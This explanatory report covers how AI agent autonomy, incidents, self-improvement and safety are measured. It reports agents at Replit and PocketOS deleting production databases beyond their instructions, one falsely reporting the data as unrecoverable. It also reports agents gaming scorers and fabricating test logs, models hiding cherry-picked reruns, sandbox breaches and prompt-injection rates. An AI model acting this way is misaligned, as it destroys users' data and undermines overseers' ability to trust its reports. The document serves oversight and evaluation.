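Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and advises governments against requiring human approval for every action. Both positions suit a company that sells agents. Its best evidence for the conclusion is that the longest turns grew steadily longer instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users had been giving existing models less autonomy than they could handle. But users may have had good reasons for that, such as knowing how much harm a mistake in their own code would do. Outsiders can't check the data, although Anthropic published most of these limitations itself.

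Anthropic has since analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. This record is much longer but still covers one vendor's product. *SWE-chat* (2026) also studies real sessions with coding agents. A language model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success rating of 50 or more, so a session rated 50 counts the same as one rated 95. The most common kind of user was an "expert nitpicker" who corrected the agent's work in detail, so the 87.5% mostly measures what people and agents achieved together.

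*SWE-chat* also examines the 50 lowest-rated sessions. In some, the agent clearly failed, because it did work unrelated to the request. In others, the user interrupted and left before the agent delivered anything. The log doesn't record why these users abandoned the job. They may have lost patience, found a better method or taken a break.

### What the builders of agents report

A survey can cover many companies' agents, but it relies on what people say about them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents. The work ran from April to November 2025.

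Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures but can't change the systems involved, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Teams told the researchers that they had restricted their agents to keep them reliable. These limits are therefore weak evidence that an agent couldn't do more, but they do count against a claim that the product works without people.

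The study also shows that many products undergo little formal testing. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, expert opinion and comparisons between versions. In the survey, 74% used people to check outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human review. Some sent low-confidence answers to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones, which is a good way to detect an overconfident agent.

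These percentages are uncertain. All questions were optional, and only 60 people answered the one about steps and 31 the one about evaluation. With 31 answers, the 74% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random, and the researchers found respondents largely through events and their professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures also cover only deployed systems, which leaves out projects that companies had abandoned. The ten-step figure dates from 2025, so it probably understates how long agents run now.

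### Self-driving cars in California

Both studies depend on somebody noticing and recording human help. California has tried to make companies record such help when they test self-driving cars on public roads. Under rules dating from 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required them to report every "disengagement". *Mutual Benefit* (2024) explains that this meant switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The rules did not define "immediate" or "safe operation", so each company had to decide which takeovers counted.

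Waymo told its drivers to take over whenever they had any doubt. According to 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Waymo then simulated what would have happened if they hadn't, and didn't count the takeovers where nothing bad would have happened. This was sensible, because a driver shouldn't hesitate for fear of spoiling the statistics, but it made the count depend on Waymo's simulator. If drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and the simulator finds that four of the takeovers were necessary, the company can report one disengagement per 25,000 miles, while a competitor that has an identical car but counts every takeover reports one per 1,000.

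Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, complained that drivers also took over as a courtesy to other road users. He added in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* that the disengagement metric encouraged companies to test on easier roads. Early figures quoted by Consumer Watchdog varied widely. Mercedes-Benz reported 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles, about one every 1.4 miles, while Volkswagen reported 260 in 14,945 miles, about one every 57 miles. Tesla reported none but did not state its mileage, so its cars may have driven without a disengagement or not been tested at all.

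The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) repeats that the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also omit tests outside California, on private roads and in simulation. Companies don't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so the reports can leave out the service that the public uses.

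California approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that dropped disengagement reporting. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than the definition above. This difference between the regulator's own descriptions may help explain why companies' counts differed.

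The replacement metrics that the DMV proposed in February include vehicles getting stuck and episodes of hard braking. To count as hard braking, the car must slow at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, among other conditions. A sensor can detect this, so a company doesn't have to judge whether the braking was necessary. For an agent, a comparable event might be a staff member editing a record while the agent still has the case open. Some of those edits would be harmless, but vendors could at least count them in the same way.

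### Help from a remote worker

Disengagement reports also left out help that doesn't switch off autonomous mode. When a robotaxi is unsure how to get past a construction site, a remote worker can suggest a route while the car keeps steering and braking itself. This would not count as a disengagement under the definition in *Mutual Benefit*.

In 2023, after a New York Times report on its remote staff, Cruise disclosed how often its robotaxis received remote assistance. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports the company's figures. Remote assistance was in session 2–4% of the time, typically once every four to five miles, with one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. A few years earlier, Cruise had reported roughly 30,000 miles per disengagement. That figure covers a different period and measures something different, but a reader who knew only that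 figure would have badly misjudged how much the cars depended on people.

Cruise's numbers can give opposite impressions of how autonomous its cars are. If a car averages 15 miles per hour, it covers five miles in 20 minutes, and a remote session lasting 3% of that time takes 36 seconds, so the car is on its own 97% of the time. But if the average trip is also about five miles, there is roughly one remote session per trip, and the share of trips completed with no human help could be quite low. The percentage of time helps to estimate how many assistants a fleet needs. The per-trip figure is closer to the human intervention rate, and would probably be more surprising to a passenger who had heard that the car drives itself.

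Cruise argued that its cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, so some of these sessions may have been unnecessary. This is a fair objection to treating every session as a failure. It would be best to report advice, approvals and takeovers separately and, for each type, to give the number of jobs with at least one.

Companies have since become less forthcoming. In 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote workers help their cars. All seven refused to disclose this, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They maintained that their cars drive safely without remote help and can reject bad advice. The report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. This case shows that remote advice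 can affect how a car drives, though not how often it causes errors.

Any log of an AI agent could leave out work done by people. The contractors who allegedly placed Nate's orders would not have appeared in a record that covered only the software's actions. A vendor has to log human help separately and match each instance to a job.

Counting the interventions still doesn't show whether they worked. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where an agent handled standardized chats and passed some of them to people. The workers maintained service quality when a problem was beyond the agent's ability. They were less effective when the customer was already frustrated, partly because they put a different amount of effort into those chats. The timing of the handover also mattered. Two companies with the same intervention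 rate could therefore have very different numbers of angry customers.

### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. The company said the assistant was doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time workers and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff.

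In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organizing its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna's account doesn't support the commentators who took this as proof that the agent had failed. The company kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 853 full-time workers. Siemiatkowski's admission was about service quality, while the original headline figure measured chat volume, so both could be accurate. The 700 was also an estimate of workload, not a count of people who had left. A buyer who hears a similar claim can ask how many people the company employed in support before and after deploying the agent, including at outsourcing firms,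 and what happened to complaints and repeat contacts.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. By SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. But Replit then used one database for both testing and real customers, so the agent had direct access to the live database, which Lemkin had not realized. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

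The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable. SaaStr describes this as lying and an attempt at concealment, but also reports that the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation on restoring data, so the false statement may have been a bad guess. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, "admitted" to panicking. A language model's explanation of its earlier actions is more generated text and poor evidence of why it acted. TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones.

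The second deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

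PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token gave access to the whole account. The agent had written rules, and the one it quoted afterwards barred destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the deletion broke the obvious intention of the rule but arguably not its wording. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands, which would help settle how much of the failure was Cursor's.

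Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Off-site backups existed, but the deletion made backups look unavailable. Crane also complained that Railway offered no tokens with narrower access. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the design led users towards the broadest kind. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent took had no delay. Railway has since added one.

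Crane and Railway each had reasons to blame the other, so the points they agree on are probably reliable. They agree that the agent had not been told to delete the volume, that the token gave it far more access than it needed, and that the command took effect at once. In both incidents, written instructions did not stop the agent, but technical limits on its access would have. Railway's reply also makes a new claim, that with its recommended connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That kind of safety claim is hard to believe, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool.

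### Why lists of incidents give no rates

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152 and the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469. Counting such entries doesn't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous, or whether one vendor's agent is worse than another's, because calculating an accident rate also requires the number of uses. If an agent deletes five databases in a million sessions one year and 20 in 20 million the next, the number of incidents quadruples while the rate falls by 80%.

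*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about reports of crashes by self-driving cars, which can't be used to compare risk without data on how much each fleet drove. Catalogues of agent incidents have the additional problem that nobody has to report to them. Lemkin and Crane both posted their stories publicly, but a company that quietly restores a backup may never appear in one. A popular product will also attract more press attention than an obscure one with the same fault.

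The count of uses should also include only sessions in which the agent could have made the mistake. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, so including its sessions would make the deletion rate look too low. A vendor could count the sessions in which its agent had permission to delete live data, and report how many ended in an unwanted deletion. In Anthropic's sample, the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible come to about 8,000 actions. Most were presumably actions such as sending an email, but checking a few hundred of them with the customers would reveal more about the rate of serious mistakes than news stories would.

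## Outside checks on claims of self-improvement

If an agent closes more tickets in June than in January, the vendor may say that the agent has taught itself. A usage log can't show whether this is true, because it records the gain but not the cause. Companies also use "self-improvement" to mean three different things.

Some agents save notes. After a few weeks at a help desk, an agent might note that one supplier always sends the tax invoice separately, and stop reporting it as missing. Other agents rewrite their own instructions or code. An agent that keeps losing track of files might write itself a better search tool. Large AI developers also say that their models help build the next models. This could lead to much better products, but the agent a customer already uses doesn't learn from it. The customer gets the improvement by moving to a new version from the developer, which the customer's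 competitors can also buy.

### Comparing a learning copy with a frozen one

If an agent keeps notes or changes its own code, a buyer can test it fairly decisively by giving new tasks to two copies of the agent. Giving the agent the same tasks before and after the claimed improvement is a reasonable start, but an agent with a memory may have stored the answers.

On the first day, the tester makes two copies of the agent with the same model version, tools and permissions. One copy goes to work and can save notes or edit its code, while the tester locks the other. After a few months, both attempt a batch of tasks that neither has seen, with the same budget, and a grader scores the results without knowing which copy produced them. The tester should run the batch on a snapshot of the working copy, so that the working copy can't learn from the test.

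In an invented example, the results look like this:

| Copy | Success in January | Success in June |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60% | 68% |
| Learning | 60% | 71% |

The frozen copy gained 8 points without learning anything, perhaps because the company had tidied its records or the June tasks were easier. The agent's own learning therefore accounts for at most 3 of the 11 points the vendor could advertise, and even those 3 could be luck. With a separate set of 200 tasks for each copy, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, and getting it down to 3 would take around 1,800 tasks per copy. Giving both copies the same tasks reduces the number needed, often by a lot, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison.

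Learning can also make an agent worse. An agent that noted a refund rule in March will keep applying it after the company changes the rule in April. The June batch should therefore include some kinds of work the agent could already do in January.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

An agent that rewrites code until its score rises may find a fault in the scoring instead of improving the code. This happened to Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer wrote kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system produced many versions of each kernel, kept the fastest and archived successful ones for later use. Sakana announced that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Faster kernels would make AI cheaper to train and run, so Sakana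 could present the system as AI improving AI.

Sakana published the kernels, and programmers on X tested them within about a day. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large speed-up. Others found the cause in the testing code. To check a kernel, the test calculated the correct answer in the ordinary way, ran the new kernel and compared the results. But the computer could give the kernel memory that still held the correct answer. A kernel that did almost none of the work could leave that answer in place and pass the test in very little time.

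Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had timed the code twice and got wildly different results, which should have made the company suspicious. Sakana admitted that its system had found a way to cheat, apologised, tightened the tests and said it would revise the paper. It handled the correction well, and outsiders could find the fault so quickly because Sakana had released its code. Still, somebody should have read the fastest kernel before Sakana announced a hundredfold gain over software that experts have tuned for years.

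Another project involving Sakana has held up better under scrutiny. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a programming agent edit its own code over 80 rounds while the underlying model stayed the same. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers used the same benchmark to choose which versions to keep, so that gain alone would be weak evidence. But the improved agent also did better when they swapped in models it had not used during the search, and an agent developed on Python tasks did better in other languages, including Rust and C++. The agent's changes to its code included better file-editing tools, which would plausibly help with any programming task.

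The agent also sometimes cheated. In one case it produced a false log of software tests it had never run. When the researchers set it to work on this problem, one version removed the markers they used to detect such fabrications and got a perfect score without fixing the problem. A company that lets an agent rewrite itself should keep the grading code where the agent can't edit it.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

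A frozen copy cannot show whether AI speeds up the development of new models, because that would require comparing Anthropic with an identical company that doesn't use Claude. Outsiders have had to rely mostly on the company's numbers. Anthropic wrote in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had produced over 90% of its code contributions in September, Infobae reported. In its August risk report, the company had described Claude's share of the code merged into its products more vaguely, as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

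This figure is a share of code, so it doesn't measure how much faster the company works. Suppose engineers used to write 1,000 lines a day. Claude's share is 90% if they still do and Claude adds 9,000, but it is also 90% if Claude writes 900 of the original 1,000. The company produces ten times as much code in the first case and the same amount in the second. The share also doesn't measure whether the code was worth writing, and people decided what most of the code should do.

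Anthropic's second figure comes closer to measuring research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had listed over sixty research tasks and rated how far AI automated each one, from 0 to 5. At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement.

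*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated its level of autonomy. In the August index, about 26% of the work was at the level where Claude leads, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work reached full autonomy.

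Part of this striking rise may come from where the threshold was set for counting work as led by Claude. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative between Claude and staff, so at least 64% was collaborative but not led by Claude. If much of that work was just below the threshold, a modest improvement in the model could double the headline figure. The share of tasks also may not show which tasks people keep. A researcher who hands over ten routine analyses but still decides what to train next has automated most of their tasks, though perhaps little of the work that requires judgment.

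Claude's role as rater is another weakness, since AI judges in other studies have been too generous to AI work. Claude had to judge who did the work rather than how good it was, which is probably easier, but written records may leave out what a researcher worked out away from the computer. Anthropic could ask staff to rate 300 of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, which would give a human estimate to within about five percentage points.

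### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held around 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and staffing. This was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

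METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the date when most employees could use it. That date matters because a model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models are never released. METR then fitted one line to the models up to October 2025 and a steeper line to later models. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, according to the graph analyzed in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), and METR put this at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

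The figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the graph could validly be read as a single large jump at Claude Mythos based on the public models alone, but that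 the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay's fit shows a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their conclusion rests partly on nonpublic evidence.

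### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A faster pace is evidence of self-improvement only if AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, as the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgment, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's role.

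Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR's figure gives AI too much credit. Researchers also need computing power to try out ideas, separately from the large runs that train finished models. Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{speed of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $C$ is the computing power for experiments. Suppose that AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles $C$ to keep up. Progress then doubles. Without the extra computing power it would have been only $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, times as fast, so AI by itself would account for 46% of the gain.

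The objection is a good one, but it relies on Anthropic's incentive to expand its research computing, which is weaker evidence than figures showing how much that computing grew. The answer also depends on which gains one credits to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI was producing more ideas to test, some people would also credit AI with the gain from those chips.

The same kind of model helps explain the very high speedups that employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since software developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Respondents to an earlier Anthropic survey had reported a fourfold gain, and Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic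 employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

Twelvefold faster work is compatible with a doubled pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster labour would have to be for progress to double. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so researchers would have to find improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times after allowing for easy improvements running out sooner. The calculation shows that the poll result is possible but not that it is right, since each step is an assumption.

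### The August risk report

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It considered the public wording an understatement and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

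The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but 2 is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

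In this unusual case, a company's claim about its AI was too weak. A buyer or investor who expects every error to be an exaggeration would have missed it.

### Agents that tried to do research alone

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether agents can do research without people, and both found that agents fall well short. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test, in which an agent had to invent a new method for the later stages of training a model. Epoch compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published this technique, and the two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen their paper. Each model got 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

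On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower. When Epoch corrected for this and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Both recognised in the logs that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A research manager who read only the write-ups could have adopted a useless method.

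GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and the human paper was probably in both models' training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither model fully solved the task even with this probable exposure to the human method, so coming up with ideas can't be the only obstacle.

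The test covers one invention and sets a high bar, because the human paper is a published success that many capable researchers with the same budget would presumably also have failed to match. Epoch's finding is good evidence against the claim that these agents can replace a research team, but a comparison with several human teams starting from scratch would better show how far behind the agents are.

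Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and authors may prefer their own approach, though they also know best where a weak answer goes wrong. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on the study, points out that most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to check.

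### Why these findings are compatible

AI can make a research group much faster without being able to replace it. For example, a hypothetical project might take ten days, with six spent writing code and analysing results and four spent choosing ideas and waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 days, slightly more than twice as fast. The AI may have written over 90% of the code, but if it had run the project alone, it might still have picked a bad idea and then described the result as a breakthrough.

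Researchers at a company choose the question and can throw out a result that looks too good. Owen and Bye removed this human help, as did Kirgis and colleagues. Their findings therefore fit Anthropic's own index, in which Claude led about a quarter of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks and may not carry over to questions without a clear answer.

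Timing also explains some of the difference. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no longer the newest models by October, and Anthropic's staff had stronger ones that the public could not use. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, so their 15% figure will probably be out of date soon.

### Assessors who depend on the company

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

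That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress attracts investors, while evidence of dangerous acceleration attracts regulators. Outsiders can't tell which conclusion the missing evidence would support. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

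Redactions have not always mattered this much. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its employee Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. Companies can more easily publish evidence of a model's abilities than details of how they trained it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in Claude's abilities, quotes Anthropic crediting human research for the gains and calling its most direct evidence the part "we are least able to substantiate publicly". Outsiders have had to take Anthropic's word for that explanation, as they have when it credited AI.

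METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR's *Updates* report funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so this free use seems unlikely to sway it. Its need for access is a more serious concern, because METR can't study a developer's internal models without permission, and a developer that dislikes one assessment can decline the next.

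METR's record suggests that this hasn't stopped it from criticising vendors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised the small staff survey behind the argument and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since. This mix of criticism and agreement suggests that METR wasn't just trying to please Anthropic or to look tough.

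An honest assessor can still be misled by selective data. After reviewing another Anthropic report in 2025, METR staff conceded that their practices would not have been adequate against a developer trying to game the review. An assessor who works from records the company supplies needs a way to check that the records are complete, such as choosing which employees to interview and which raw logs to open.

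Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to its own risk staff's. Using several organisations would help because a company would find it harder to drop all of them after a bad result, and they could check each other's reading of evidence the public never sees. It would help more if they could jointly decide what to redact and the company could only object. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report. The FTC's plan to demand information from METR could have a similar effect.

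## Tests of claims that agents are safe

Outside assessors also test vendors' claims that their agents are safe, which could mean at least four things. The agent may keep to its permissions, for example by using only the accounts it was given. It may resist manipulation by outsiders, who can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads (an attack called prompt injection). It may refuse harmful requests from its own user. Or it may lack dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

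An agent can do well on one kind of safety test and badly on another. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection, but the same model attacked real organisations during security tests in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of 20 models in one recent comparison, but it can also break into a hardened simulated company network without help. If a vendor says its agent has "passed safety testing", a buyer should ask what kind of tests it passed.

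Dangerous abilities are the easiest of the four to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, distinguishes tests of capability, which measure what a model can do, from tests of alignment, which measure whether it reliably acts as intended. AISI describes alignment testing as a much harder scientific problem because it has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect good behaviour or training to do well on them.

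### What a breach rate means

Alignment tests usually measure how often an agent misbehaves. In November 2026, Anthropic reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment where an agent can run code without affecting anything else. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

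The fall from 39% to about 3% is a big improvement, and a few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to rule out luck. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means nothing in practice. Anthropic would need around 60,000 scenarios per model to reduce the margin of error to 0.2 points.

A rate of 3.1% also doesn't mean that the agent will break its limits in 3.1% of a customer's jobs, because most jobs give it less opportunity to do so than the scenarios do. If one job in 100 offered a similar opportunity, a company that gave the agent 100,000 jobs could expect about 31 breaches, compared with 390 from Mythos 5. Whether 31 is acceptable depends on what the agent could access.

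A model's rate can vary a lot between tests. Anthropic also built a cybersecurity exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, twice its rate in the weakened sandbox. The rate can also depend on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against cheating became stricter, although a stricter version increased it in four models. A vendor could honestly report either figure, so buyers need to know what the tester told the agent.

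Most of these tests also involve only one agent. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't rely on a low cheating rate from tests of a single agent.

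### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes fooling the scoring system and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

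| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the test can't reliably rank models a few points apart, though it easily separates 4% from 50%. Like average success rates, these figures don't show whether an agent always cheats in one scenario or occasionally in all 25. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which help distinguish these cases.

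The ranking is different for prompt injection. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. It ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% over 15 attempts would mean about 17% per attempt, so a vendor could make the same weakness look much smaller by quoting the rate per attempt.

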